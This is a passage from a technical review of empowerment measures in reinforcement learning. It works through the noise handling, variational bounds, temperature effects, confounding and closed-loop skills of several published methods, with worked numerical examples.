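(Differential entropy can be negative, but the difference between two such entropies still gives ordinary mutual information.) In state 1 the agent can choose among about ten distinguishable outcomes, while in state 2 noise hides almost all of the effect of its actions. Yet total variance and entropy are both higher in state 2. A reward for entropy or spread alone, whether calculated from a model or learned, would therefore lead the agent to state 2, where it has almost no control.

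In their 2013 paper *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise*, Salge, Glackin and Polani acknowledged that their earlier method treated noise as the same in every state. They corrected this by measuring the covariance between actions and sensor readings separately in each state. They then treated the variation in sensor readings that a linear function of the actions could not predict as that state's noise.

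They tested the method with two disc-shaped agents that could bounce off each other. For each starting position of the first agent, they simulated 625 four-step action sequences ten times each. The second agent either steered at random, moved in a straight line or stayed fixed. The risk of collision lowered the first agent's empowerment substantially when the second agent steered at random, and much less in the other two cases. When the first agent chose its movements to increase its empowerment, only three of its plotted trajectories hit the randomly steering agent, while most hit the one moving in a straight line. Collisions did no damage, so the first agent had a reason to avoid them only when it could not predict their effects.

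The correction has its own weakness, because a linear model treats nonlinear effects as noise. The simulator was deterministic when the second agent was predictable, so the "noise" in those cases must have come from nonlinear effects. In an extreme case, an agent chooses a number a between −1 and 1 and the outcome is a². The action determines the outcome exactly, but the covariance between them is zero if a and −a are equally likely. The method would then report no empowerment even though the agent controls the outcome.

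### C-STEP and the entropy of the next state

The noiseless shortcut has since reappeared in robot navigation. Daubt and Redder (2026), in *C-STEP*, consider deterministic robots in continuous space, for which ordinary empowerment is infinite. They redefine it as the largest differential entropy that the agent can give its next state:

E(s) = max over p(a) of h(S'|s)

A uniform distribution has the most entropy of any distribution over a given region, so this is the logarithm of the volume the robot can reach, the continuous counterpart of log₂ K.

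To justify dropping the noise term, they imagine adding Gaussian noise of fixed standard deviation ε to every outcome. The noise term is then ln(ε√(2πe)) nats for every state and action. Subtracting this constant doesn't change how states rank, so they conclude that entropy alone is an adequate measure.

That conclusion is exactly right if the noise term is the same for every state and action, and h(S') is the entropy of the outcome with the noise included. The noise can then be any size. Daubt and Redder, however, use the entropy of the outcome before the noise is added. The two entropies agree only in the limit as the noise shrinks to zero.

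With a single Gaussian channel, this substitution preserves the ranking of states but not the differences between their values. If P is 1 in one state and 0.25 in another, the noiseless entropies differ by 1 bit. If N is the same in both states, the empowerments differ by 0.98 bits when N is 0.01, but by only 0.12 bits when N is 4. The size of the difference matters when an agent weighs empowerment against another reward.

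In two dimensions, even the ranking of states can change. Suppose the actions in state A produce variances of 100 and 0.01 along two independent axes, and those in state B produce a variance of 2 along each. Without noise, the entropy of the outcomes is 1 bit higher in B. With a noise variance of 1 on both axes, empowerment is 3.34 bits in A and 1.58 in B. The noise hides almost all the variation along A's narrow axis, but the agent still has many distinguishable options along the long one. The shortcut therefore needs noise that is constant and small compared with the agent's reach in every direction.

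The argument fails if the noise differs between states, because the number to subtract then differs too. In the two-state example, it is −1.27 bits for state 1 and 3.05 bits for state 2, and leaving it out reverses the ranking. Running the simulator without noise would rank those two states correctly, but only because state 1 also has the larger P. If state 2 had P = 4 and N = 64, its empowerment would still be 0.04 bits, but the noiseless entropy would wrongly rank it first.

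Noise that varies between actions causes the same problem within a single state. An agent with the button that changes a still screen can maximise entropy by pressing it fifteen times out of sixteen. All sixteen images are then equally likely, so the entropy is 4 bits, but the agent's empowerment is only 1 bit.

Daubt and Redder tested C-STEP in settings close to its assumptions. Their program simulates possible trajectories, estimates the volume that their end positions cover and subtracts the part that ends in collisions. It multiplies the logarithm of the remaining volume by a safety coefficient and uses the result to scale a reward for approaching the target. A simulated drone with the ordinary reward succeeded 82 per cent of the time across 100 obstacle arrangements. With C-STEP, it succeeded between 89 and 99 per cent of the time, depending on the coefficient, but the safest version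 took 7.63 seconds to clear the obstacle, compared with 6.56 for the ordinary reward. These results support reachable volume as a safety measure for a predictable robot, although Daubt and Redder did not compare it with other safety methods or test for statistical significance.

They also write that the implementation "naturally extends to stochastic systems", since it needs only a simulator. The program would run, but it would count the spread caused by noise as part of the drone's reach. Suppose a drone can reach any point in a cube one metre wide, and random gusts then displace it by up to half a metre either way along each axis. With enough samples, the end positions fill a cube two metres wide, with eight times the volume. In open air, the gusts would make the drone harder to control but add 3 bits to its score. Near a wall, they could lower the score, because C-STEP subtracts trajectories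 that end in a crash.

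## The variational lower bound and the learned source distribution, 2015 to 2017

The methods described so far need a table of probabilities, a simulator or a simple model of the noise. An agent that learns from a camera usually has none of these. Even a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible values, too many for a program to list, let alone estimate a probability for each. In *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Mohamed and Rezende (2015) avoided this problem by training a neural network to estimate the agent's actions from the images before and after them. If the estimates are usually right, the actions must have effects that an observer can tell apart.

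Many later methods use the same idea. *Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) lists eight that use it to learn skills, which are reusable behaviours. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) adopts it as the reward for a practical version of AIXI, an idealised learning agent.

### Guessing the action from the outcome

The method starts from the second form of mutual information:

I(A;S'|s) = H(A|s) − H(A|S',s)

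The entropy of the actions, H(A|s), is easy to calculate because the program sets the source distribution. The other term is hard to calculate because it depends on the posterior p(a|s,s'), the probability that the agent took action a given that it started in state s and ended in state s'. Calculating this posterior requires all the transition probabilities.

In 2003, Barber and Agakov, in *The IM Algorithm*, replaced the posterior with a decoder q(a|s,s'), which can be any model that assigns probabilities to actions. They were studying noisy communication, including a base station that has to separate the signals of several mobile phones. In the notation used here, their expression is

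B = H(A|s) + E[log q(a|s,s')]

where E is the average over actions drawn from the source and the outcomes that follow them. Subtracting B from the true mutual information cancels H(A|s) and leaves

I − B = E[log p(a|s,s') − log q(a|s,s')]

For each outcome s', the average of this difference over actions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between posterior and decoder, Σ p log(p/q), which is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. B therefore never exceeds the mutual information, and the gap between them is the average KL divergence over outcomes. Karl, Benbouzid and colleagues give the full derivation in *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (2017).

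B is easier to estimate in practice because it contains no logarithm of a transition probability. A program can estimate B by letting the agent act, observing the outcome and looking up the probability that the decoder assigned to the action the agent took.

In the lever room, a good decoder identifies the lever from the lamp with certainty. If the levers are chosen equally often, B is 2 + log₂ 1 = 2 bits. In the screen room, the best decoder gives each of the four actions a probability of ¼ regardless of the image, so B is 2 + log₂ ¼ = 0 bits.

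No decoder can score above zero in the screen room, because the mutual information there is zero for every source distribution. A decoder whose predictions depend on the images scores below zero. Suppose that, for each image, it gives one action a probability of 0.7 and the other three 0.1 each. The action it favors is correct a quarter of the time, so B is 2 + ¼ log₂ 0.7 + ¾ log₂ 0.1, or −0.62 bits. Negative values occur in practice, and Barber and Agakov left a few out of one of their plots for clarity.

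B does not include the entropy of the outcome, so no term in it grows with the number of images. Training also does not reward the decoder for representing the screen, because the screen does not help identify the action. Some models predict an action from the observations before and after it. *Agent-Controller Representations* (2022) describes these models as invariant to exogenous noise, although the features they learn can omit parts of the agent's real state.

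This protection holds for the exact average over all possible transitions, but not when a decoder is scored on a small sample it has memorised.

### Real control that the decoder misses

An imperfect decoder always makes B too low. This would do little harm if the error were the same in every state, but noise can make the error much larger in some states than in others.

Suppose a room has eight levers, each lighting its own lamp, and the agent sees the lamps as small dots in a picture full of random static. An observer who knew where to look could always read the lamps, so the static doesn't reduce the agent's empowerment, which is 3 bits. A decoder that hasn't yet learned which pixels matter might give the right lever a probability of 0.4 each time, making the lower bound B equal to 3 + log₂ 0.4 = 1.68 bits. In a quiet room with four levers and a perfect decoder, B is 2 bits, so an agent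 using B as its reward would choose the room where it has less control. The ranking is wrong whenever the decoder gives the right lever in the noisy room a probability below one half.

The decoder may also be too simple to use the information it receives. In the earlier example of the coin and the lamp, an agent that sees both has 1 bit of empowerment, but only the two together identify its action. If the decoder can only add separate evidence from each, as a logistic regression does, its best prediction is always 50 per cent and B is zero.

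Karl and colleagues use Gaussian decoders, which can express only one best guess with some spread around it. This is a problem when two very different actions have the same effect. In the earlier example where the outcome is a², each outcome could have come from a or −a. The best single Gaussian is centred on zero, where neither action lies, and is wide enough to cover both. If the agent picks a uniformly between −1 and 1, B is 0.40 bits, although the true mutual information is infinite without noise. The linear Gaussian method gave zero for this case, so the decoder is a small improvement. A source that used only positive actions would remove the ambiguity, which is one reason to train the source and the decoder together.

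Later work treats loose bounds as a serious practical problem. For example, *Latent-Predictive Empowerment* (2024) says a tighter bound let an earlier method learn large sets of skills in random environments.

### How the 2015 algorithm works

Mohamed and Rezende alternate between improving the decoder and improving the source, as Barber and Agakov had done with the decoder and the channel. The decoder step is standard supervised learning. The program uses records of where the agent started, what it did and where it ended up to adjust the decoder so that it gives higher probability to the actions the agent took. The entropy of the source is fixed during this step, so raising the average log-probability of those actions raises B towards the true mutual information.

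For a sequence of actions, the decoder multiplies one probability per action. In the printed formula, each probability depends on the start, the end and the previous action. This saves computation but can miss some of the agent's control. Suppose an agent takes three binary actions and a display then shows whether their sum is odd. If the actions are random, they share 1 bit with the display. Identifying the third action requires knowing the first two, but the decoder uses only the second. It therefore gives every action a probability of ½, and B is 3 − 3 = 0 bits. If the source always chose the same first action, B would be 1 bit.

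The source step asks how recognisable each action is. The measure is the average log-probability that the decoder gives to action a when the agent takes it:

u(s,a) = Σ p(s'|s,a) ln q(a|s,s')

The obvious objective is to choose the source ω(a|s) that makes B as large as possible. With continuous actions, this can go wrong, because spreading the actions ever more widely can increase their entropy without limit. Mohamed and Rezende therefore put a cap on the entropy, which changes its weight in the objective:

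maximise (1/β) H(A|s) + E[ln q(a|s,s')]

The number β is an inverse temperature, a term from physics. If β is 1, the objective is B itself. For any positive β, the best source is

ω*(a|s) = exp(β u(s,a)) / Z(s)

where Z(s) is the sum of exp(β u(s,a)) over all actions and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Putting this source back into the objective gives a value of (1/β) ln Z(s).

When β is 1, the formula gives the right value in both rooms. In the lever room, a perfect decoder makes u zero for all four levers, so Z is 4 and the value is ln 4, which is 1.39 nats or 2 bits. In the screen room, u is ln ¼ for every action, so Z is 1 and the value is zero.

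If β is 1 and the decoder equals the true posterior, the source step matches a Blahut–Arimoto step. Then u(s,a) is ln ω(a|s) plus the distinctiveness d(a), so the new source is the old one multiplied by exp(d(a)) and rescaled. Mohamed and Rezende give this derivation with a general β, but their last line is correct only when β is 1. For any other β, the old source should also be raised to the power β.

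The remaining difficulty is calculating Z. An agent with five actions and a horizon of five steps has 3,125 possible sequences, and one with nine actions, as in one of their mazes, has 59,049. Mohamed and Rezende avoid the sum by training two more quantities. One is an ordinary probability distribution h(a|s), and the other is a single number for each state, ψ(s). They adjust both to minimise

E[(β ln q(a|s,s') − ln h(a|s) − ψ(s))²]

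The outcome s' is random, but the average minimizes squared error, so the target for ln h + ψ is βu. If the fit is perfect, h is the best source, and ψ(s) must equal ln Z(s) because the probabilities in h add up to 1. The empowerment estimate is then ψ(s)/β, which the program can calculate with one pass through a network.

During training, the agent draws a sequence of actions from the source and carries it out. The program then uses the result to update the decoder, the source, ψ and the network that turns images into states. The agent chooses its next action to maximize the expected value of ψ(s)/β.

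### Why the learned value is an estimate and not a bound

The variational bound B cannot exceed the true mutual information when its expectation is computed exactly, but the estimate ψ(s)/β can, because it is the output of a regression and can be too high or too low.

To see how it can be too high, hold the decoder and h fixed and let μ be the distribution of actions in the training data for some state. The best ψ for that state is the average of β ln q − ln h over those actions. With β at 1, this is

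ψ(s) = B for the source μ + KL(μ‖h)

The expression is now the bound plus a divergence that is zero if h matches the actions in the data and positive otherwise. Suppose the agent in the screen room has taken its four actions equally often, and a perfect decoder gives each a probability of ¼. If h wrongly gives one action a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the best ψ is 0.43 nats. The error in h alone gives the state a positive score, even though the agent has no control.

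Further training should reduce this error, because a better h lowers the squared error. The error is most likely to persist in states the agent seldom visits, or where the network for h is too simple. It comes from a mismatch between two distributions over actions, so more randomness on the screen does not directly increase it. An agent that picks the state with the highest estimate will tend to pick states where the error is positive.

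*Relative Variational Intrinsic Control* (2020) argues that empowerment-based methods can succeed without a proper lower bound, because its own method and an earlier one were stable without it. This is reasonable if success means learning useful behaviour, but stable training does not show that an uncontrollable state scores zero, which the bound would guarantee.

### The effect of temperature

Even a perfect fit gives the wrong value if β is not 1. Suppose the decoder is calibrated, meaning that it equals the true posterior. The objective then becomes

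(1/β) H(A|s) − H(A|S',s) = I(A;S'|s) + ((1 − β)/β) H(A|s)

This is the mutual information plus a multiple of the entropy of the actions. If β is below 1, the multiple is positive, and the agent gets credit for choosing at random whether or not its choices do anything. In a state where it has no control, the best source is uniform over the set of actions A, and the score is

((1 − β)/β) ln|A|

where |A| is the number of actions. With β at ½ and 16 actions, this is ln 16, or 2.77 nats. An agent with four actions and full control of four outcomes also scores 2.77 nats, because its true 1.39 nats are doubled. With β at 1, the two scores are 0 and 1.39.

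The table gives the score in nats for several situations, assuming a calibrated decoder and the best source for each β.

| Situation | β = ½ | β = 1 (exact) | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 actions without effect | 2.77 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 actions without effect | 1.39 | 0 | 0 |
| Four levers, four lamps | 2.77 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| A switch that always works | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| A switch that gives the wrong result one time in ten | 1.06 | 0.37 | 0.02 |

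The false credit in the first two rows comes from action entropy, not noise. The 16 useless actions score 2.77 nats whether the agent faces a blank wall, a still picture or a screen full of static. An agent misled in this way would seek out states with many useless actions, but it would not be particularly drawn to a television.

When β is above 1, the estimate is too low, especially where control is noisy. With β at 2, the perfect switch keeps half its value and the unreliable switch keeps almost none. In a state without control, a source that picks its actions at random would score below zero, so the best source always picks the same action and scores zero.

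A strict derivation from the cap on entropy allows only β ≥ 1. The standard method for such a constraint subtracts a penalty of λ times the entropy, with λ ≥ 0, so the weight on the entropy, 1/β, equals 1 − λ and cannot exceed 1. A β below 1 rewards extra entropy instead of limiting it, but the algorithm still accepts such a value because it treats β as an ordinary setting.

One might expect a β below 1 to be harmless if every state offers the same number of actions. But it also changes how much credit the agent gets for duplicate actions. In a deterministic world where n₁ actions lead to one outcome, n₂ to another and so on, the best score for β below 1 is

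(1/β) ln(n₁^(1−β) + n₂^(1−β) + …)

With β set to ½, the score can rank two states in the wrong order. Suppose that each state has 100 actions. In the first state, the actions divide evenly between two outcomes, and the score is 5.30 nats, while the correct value is 0.69. In the second, 98 actions lead to one outcome and the remaining two each lead to an outcome of their own. This state has three reachable outcomes and a correct value of 1.10 nats, but it scores only 4.95. When the actions are sequences of several steps, many of them lead to the same outcome in this way.

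Mohamed and Rezende do not report their value of β. It was probably close to 1 in their main test, because with β at ½ and 3,125 action sequences, even a powerless state would score ln 3,125, or 8.05 nats, whereas their plotted estimates lie roughly between 1.5 and 3. Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reused the estimator to help agents learn from demonstrations and set β to 1 in all their experiments.

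### Actions that copy the screen

So far, actions have been drawn at random from a source distribution that depends only on the starting state s. If the actions instead respond to something the estimator leaves out, both B and the true mutual information can be positive even when the agent controls nothing.

The earlier example of an agent that chooses its action by looking at a lasting picture shows how large the error can be. Suppose the agent sorts the sixteen images into four groups of four and has one action for each group. If the estimator's starting state includes only the agent's position, the actions look random, with 2 bits of entropy. A decoder given the later picture can identify every action, because the picture has not changed. B is therefore 2 + 0 = 2 bits, the same as for four working levers.

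B is still a valid lower bound on the mutual information between the logged actions and the later screen. They share 2 bits because the earlier picture affects both.

Conditioning on the full starting state removes the error. Once the estimator includes the current image in s, the action is predictable from s alone, so H(A|s) is zero and the mutual information is zero too. If the estimator conditions only on some partial description K of the full starting state S, and the actions have no effect, the false control has two limits:

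I(A;S'|K) ≤ H(A|K) and I(A;S'|K) ≤ I(S;S'|K)

False control cannot exceed either the entropy of the actions given K or the information that the full starting state adds to K about the future. Noise that is redrawn independently at every step therefore causes no false control, because the present image does not help predict the next one. Persistent noise does cause it. If the screen keeps its picture 90 per cent of the time and otherwise draws a new one from all sixteen, the logged actions share 1.50 bits of information with the next picture.

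Full conditioning can underestimate control when the agent's behaviour is too regular. If the agent in the lever room always chooses its lever by looking at a picture on the wall, H(A|s) is zero once s includes the picture, so the estimate is zero even though all four levers work. The log has no record of what another lever would have done in the same situation. The estimate can measure control there only if the agent makes some choices at random, as the definition of Klyubin and colleagues requires.

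*Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) makes a similar connection to scientific experiments. To test a causal claim, people vary one thing and check whether another changes with it, which amounts to looking for high mutual information between actions and outcomes. Intentional actions often justify a causal conclusion, but only if they have the features of a good experimental intervention, which an action that copies the screen lacks.

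Mohamed and Rezende's published procedure is well protected against confounding. It draws fresh actions from a source conditioned only on s, conditions the decoder on the same s, and fixes the whole action sequence before the first outcome occurs. Confounding becomes a risk when someone applies the same formulas to logs from a different controller, such as a person or a program with a memory or better sensors.

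Qureshi and colleagues avoid this kind of common cause by training on actions from the agent's own policy, which receives the same state as the decoder. But this policy replaces the source distribution and also has to imitate an expert. If the expert always pulls the same lever, a policy that imitates it closely has almost no action entropy, so the ideal value of ψ falls towards zero. The estimate then depends more on how the agent behaves than on what it could do.

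Research on learning from recorded data often rules out the problem by assumption. Levine, Stone and Zhang (2025), in *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets*, study how to find the controllable part of a scene in videos that have no record of the actions. Like several earlier papers, they assume that the recorded agents chose their actions using only the controllable part of the state, and they cite an earlier justification that expert agents "would not make decisions based on noise". This is plausible for static on a screen, but less plausible as a claim about everything an agent cannot control. For example, a good driver brakes at a red light but has no influence over it, so in the driver's log, braking is correlated with the light still being red a second later.

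Levine and colleagues suggest comparing sets of recordings from two agents that behave differently in the same environment. Features the agents control should change differently in the two sets, and features outside their control should change in the same way. The comparison depends on the same assumption. If one driver obeys traffic lights and the other ignores them, the relationship between the car's movements and the lights will differ between the recordings, even though neither driver controls the lights.

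A related error can arise when a program has no record of actions and has to infer them. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) examines models that infer a hidden "action" from two successive video frames and use it to reconstruct the later one. Uncontrolled information from the later frame leaks into the inferred action because it helps reconstruct that frame. In the extreme case, the inferred action in the screen room would be the number of the next image. It would share all 4 bits with the next screen, and no choice of starting state would reveal the mistake, because the "action" was derived from the outcome.

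### What the tests covered

Mohamed and Rezende compared their estimates with exact values in rooms and mazes that had no moving objects and at most 400 states. They calculated the exact values with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, while their own method received only images of 20 by 20 pixels. The agent could move in four directions or stay put, and it planned five steps ahead.

The maps of estimated and exact empowerment matched closely in three layouts. In both, empowerment was highest in the centre of a large room, at the centre of a cross-shaped room and near the doors in a two-room layout. For the two rooms, the paper reports a correlation of 1.00 and an R² of 0.90, which cannot both describe a simple straight-line fit because a correlation of 1.00 would make R² equal to 1. The 1.00 is probably the slope, because in the published version Mohamed and Rezende print the fitted line beside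 the plot with a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.083 nats. An R² of 0.90 implies a correlation of about 0.95.

This is good evidence that the method can learn empowerment from images, but it does not test whether the method resists noise. Nothing in these rooms moved at random, so a program that counted reachable cells, or maximised the entropy of the agent's final position, would have passed the same test. A randomly flickering panel in one room, outside the agent's control, would have distinguished the methods. The exact empowerment would still have been easy to calculate if the panel had only a few images.

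The other experiments had no exact values for comparison. An agent in a maze walled off a flow of lava, and another went first to a key and then to the door it opened. Empowerment was high around boxes that the agent could push and low around a fixed one. In the experiment closest to a test of noise, a predator chased the agent and, if it caught the agent, sent it to a random new location. The agent learned to escape. This is consistent with a measure that gives noise no value, since a reward for varied outcomes might have made capture attractive. But Mohamed and Rezende did not test such a reward for comparison, and they describe the behaviour without measuring how often the agent escaped.

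Karl and colleagues changed how the source learns. They object that without a model of the world, direct maximisation of the bound over the source collapses into maximising the source's entropy. A change in the source alters the decoder's success only through what the world does in response, and a program cannot calculate a gradient through a world it has no model of. Mohamed and Rezende had restored the connection with their squared-error fit. Karl and colleagues instead use a model that the program can differentiate, either known in advance or learned from data. For each state, the program draws an action from the source, simulates one step and adjusts the source and the decoder together to raise ln q − ln ω. This removes β from the estimate of empowerment. (A parameter with the same name in their paper controls how strongly empowerment affects the behaviour policy.)

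Actions drawn inside a model also cannot depend on anything outside the simulated state. Common causes can still be a problem, because a model learned from logs may already treat a correlation as an effect. If the model has learned that braking keeps a traffic light red, simulated braking will appear to control the light.

In one of their experiments, four balls shared a box, and each had no direct control over the other three. Each ball chose its own pushes using its position, its speed and 40 laser measurements of distance. The trained balls kept away from the walls, moved towards the centre and were less likely to bump into one another than balls pushed at random. On average, they moved at each position much as a single ball alone in the box did.

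The other balls therefore did not prevent the method from learning sensible behaviour. However, they followed the same learned policy, so they were not pure noise. The balls also tended to stay closer together than they did under random pushes. Karl and colleagues attribute this to the larger changes in the laser readings at short range. Some of those changes come from the ball's own movement, which is real influence, and some from its neighbours' movement, which should not add to its empowerment. The experiment does not separate these two sources, and there were no exact values to check the estimates against.

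*Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2020) found that estimates of this kind can rank states wrongly even without random disturbances. It compared both methods with a new one that learns a Gaussian channel. All three succeeded with a ball in a box. On a pendulum, where empowerment should be highest in the upright position, only the Gaussian method stabilised the pendulum consistently, although the method of Karl and colleagues produced an empowerment map similar to the reference. When the input was images, the 2015 method failed to give the upright position a high value. The reference map came from a linear Gaussian approximation, the same kind of model that the new method assumes, so the comparison of maps somewhat favours that method. But this bias does not easily explain the 2015 method's failure at the upright position, since several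 earlier methods with different assumptions had also found that empowerment peaks there.

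## Skills that react to the world, 2016 to 2021

Mohamed and Rezende's method, like most earlier ones, measures an agent's control using only plans fixed before the first outcome occurs. Few real agents act that way. A driver can reach any street in the city by watching the road, but would soon crash if they chose every turn of the wheel in advance. When outcomes are random, measuring control with fixed plans can greatly underestimate it.

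In the earlier example, where a lamp lights if the agent's choice differs from a coin, suppose the agent sees the coin before it chooses and only the lamp is visible at the end. Empowerment over fixed plans is still zero, but an agent that bases its choice on the coin can light the lamp or leave it dark every time, which is 1 bit of control.

Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, replaced fixed plans with closed-loop skills, which they call options. They show why these are needed with a "dangerous" grid world, which has a narrow corridor and an open square whose cells alternate in colour like a chessboard. On one colour only left and right moves are safe, and on the other only up and down. Any other action sends the agent to a corner of the corridor, where it has only a small chance of escaping at each step. Even a safe move sometimes leaves the agent where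 it was, so an agent that doesn't observe its position soon can't tell which colour it is on. If safe moves worked 80 per cent of the time, for example, the best fixed plan of six steps would have only a 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, chance of avoiding the trap.

Gregor and colleagues calculated the exact open-loop empowerment of each cell for plans of one to six steps. Empowerment was low in the square and fell further as the plans grew longer, so an agent guided by it would prefer to stay in the corridor. With closed-loop skills, the agent learned to travel safely to different parts of the square. Gregor and colleagues state that closed-loop empowerment grows quadratically with the length of the option, but strictly it is the number of reachable cells that grows quadratically, and empowerment is the logarithm of that number.

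### Explicit skills

In the simpler of their two algorithms, each episode begins with the program drawing a skill Ω from a distribution p(Ω|s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The policy π(a|s,Ω) then chooses every action by looking at both the current state and the skill. When the policy stops, in a final state s_f, a decoder q tries to work out from s₀ and s_f which skill the agent was following. The agent receives the reward

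r = log q(Ω|s₀,s_f) − log p(Ω|s₀)

The program trains the decoder to identify the skill that was used and trains the policy to earn more reward. It can also choose well-rewarded skills more often. The average reward is the Barber–Agakov bound with a skill in place of an action, so its exact expectation never exceeds I(Ω;S_f|s₀).

These skills keep the noise resistance of the exact definition because the program draws Ω before any noise occurs, so a coin toss during the episode cannot influence the draw. The earlier proof for independent noise therefore still holds for a coin that the agent only watches, with Ω in place of A. Noise that interferes with the agent's movements still lowers the value, but the agent can now reduce this loss by correcting its course.

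Explicit skills also remove the problem of actions that copy the screen. If every skill includes pressing whichever button matches the current picture, the agent's actions correlate with the screen, but the skill doesn't. The decoder has to guess the skill, so this copying doesn't help it.

Gregor and colleagues tested the algorithm in a grid where the agent had a 20 per cent chance of being pushed in a random direction after each step. They gave it 30 equally likely skills, and the skills learned to end in different, compact areas of the grid. However, the number of skills limits the estimate, which with 30 skills cannot exceed log₂ 30, or 4.91 bits, however much control the agent has. Kwon objects in *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) that a designer rarely has the information needed to choose this number well.

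Training was a bigger obstacle. The algorithm worked with a small set of skills and a linear model, but when Gregor and colleagues substituted neural networks, it failed unless they alternated between holding the reward fixed while the policy learned and holding the policy fixed while the reward learned. The algorithm also discouraged exploration. When the agent reaches an unfamiliar state, the decoder has not yet learned which skill leads there, so it probably guesses wrong and the agent earns a low reward. A curiosity-driven agent, by contrast, tends to seek out unfamiliar states because its predictions fail there.

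### Implicit skills

The second algorithm does without a skill index. One policy, π^p, chooses each action from the history so far. A decoder, π^q, sees the same history and the final observation, and guesses each action. The reward for the episode is

r = Σ [log π^q(aₜ|τₜ,s_f) − log π^p(aₜ|τₜ)]

where τₜ stands for all states and actions up to the moment of choosing aₜ. An action earns a positive reward if knowing how the episode ended makes that action easier to guess. The decoder can learn from any recorded episode, including random ones, which makes training much easier, and the number of skills has no preset limit.

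In a 25-by-25 grid with four rooms, the agent reached an estimated 6.0 nats, or about 403 distinguishable final states, and passed through narrow doors that a random walk rarely finds. In a 6-by-6 grid with three movable blocks, it reached 7.1 nats, or about 1,200 states.

Gregor and colleagues also ran two tests with noise that the agent could not control. In the first, two distractors moved randomly around the four-room grid, visible to the agent but unable to affect it. The estimates were the same with and without them. In the second, the agent could raise or lower either of two digits, and the program displayed each digit as a randomly chosen handwritten example. There were 3.6 billion possible pairs of images but only 100 pairs of digits. After ten actions, the estimate was 4.6 nats, which corresponds to 99.5 states. A reward for varied images would have been far higher, so this is good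 evidence that the original implicit reward ignores noise in appearance.

The experiments compared open-loop and closed-loop agents in grids where random pushes followed each step. The table gives the estimated number of states each agent could reach reliably.

| Environment | Steps | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid, 10 by 10 | 10 | 3.7 | 12.6 |
| Open grid, 10 by 10 | 20 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
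| Four rooms, 15 by 15 | 15 | 3.3 | 19.0 |
| Four rooms, 25 by 25 | 25 | 4.7 | 45.9 |

Both agents used the implicit algorithm, but the open-loop agent saw only the start and end of the episode. The gap between their results is large enough to support using feedback. The closed-loop numbers are less reliable as counts of states, because Kwon later showed that the implicit reward is not the full mutual information when the world is random.

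### Kwon's correction

Kwon starts from the fact that an implicit option has no index, so the option has to be the whole trajectory ξ of states and actions. The final state is the last part of the trajectory. To calculate the mutual information between ξ and s_f, one compares the probability of the trajectory with and without knowledge of where it ended:

log [p(ξ|s_f) / p(ξ)] = Σ log [p(aₜ|τₜ,s_f) / p(aₜ|τₜ)] + Σ log [p(sₜ₊₁|τₜ,aₜ,s_f) / p(sₜ₊₁|τₜ,aₜ)]

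The sum over actions is the original reward, with the decoder used in place of p(aₜ|τₜ,s_f). Gregor and colleagues had left out the sum over transitions. This makes no difference in a deterministic world, where every transition has probability 1 whether or not the final state is known, but the omitted ratio can be large in a random world. Kwon calls it a bias and gives the extreme case of a transition that the agent must undergo to reach s_f, even though other transitions were possible.

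Kwon proposes two ways to restore the ratio. The first trains two extra models of the next state, one of which also receives the final state as input. Both models need a list of all possible states, so the second method instead adds a little Gaussian noise to the states and fits a mixture of ten Gaussians to them.

Kwon points out that both methods give an estimate rather than a lower bound. Errors in the model that ignores the final state raise the estimate, and errors in the model that uses it lower the estimate. With accurate models, both methods approach the true mutual information between trajectory and final state.

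### What the corrected reward measures

That mutual information is a poor measure of control. Kwon does not discuss this consequence for noise, but one can derive it from Kwon's equations. By Bayes' rule,

p(ξ|s_f) / p(ξ) = p(s_f|ξ) / p(s_f|s₀)

The trajectory contains the final state, so p(s_f|ξ) is 1. With perfect models, the corrected reward for an episode is therefore −log p(s_f|s₀), which depends only on how rare the final state is. Its average is H(S_f|s₀), the entropy of the final state. Taking averages of the two sums gives

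H(S_f|s₀) = Σ I(Aₜ;S_f|τₜ) + Σ I(Sₜ₊₁;S_f|τₜ,Aₜ)

The terms with Aₜ make up the original reward and measure how much the agent's choices reveal about the final state. The terms with Sₜ₊₁ measure how much the environment's responses, including purely random ones, reveal about the final state.

When an agent only watches a coin land, the result gives no information about the agent's action, so the original reward is log 1 = 0. The transition had a probability of ½ beforehand and 1 given the final state, so the correction is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. In the screen room, it is 4 bits. For a one-step option, the correction averages H(S'|A), the noise term that empowerment is supposed to subtract. In a single episode, it equals −log p(s'|s,a), the reward of a curiosity-driven agent with a perfect model.

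Kwon's algebra is correct, but an agent cannot choose a trajectory as it can choose a skill. The trajectory includes noise that the agent does not control, such as the result of a fair coin flip.

Two further examples show how the measures differ when the agent has some control. In the first, three lamps stand in a circle. Two are selected at random, the agent sees which two, and it lights either the left or the right one of the pair. An agent that wants to light a particular lamp can do so only if that lamp is one of the two, which happens two times out of three. The second example uses the transition probabilities from a branching "tree" in Kwon's tests. An agent that tries to go left succeeds 80 per cent of the time and otherwise stays put. An agent that tries to go right succeeds only 20 per cent of the time, goes left 60 per cent of the time and otherwise stays put.

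The table gives the highest value, in bits, that each measure can take. It assumes perfect decoders and models, and enough explicit skills.

| Situation | Fixed plans | Explicit skills | Original implicit reward | Corrected implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four levers, four lamps | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A coin the agent merely watches | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Random screen, actions without effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
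| A coin the agent sees before it sets the lamp | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two of three lamps on offer | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 1.58 |
| One move in Kwon's tree | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1.37 |

The values never decrease from left to right. A fixed plan is one kind of skill, so allowing more kinds cannot lower the maximum. An observer who sees the whole history recognises the effects of the agent's choices at least as well as one who sees only the end. The correction then adds a nonnegative quantity.

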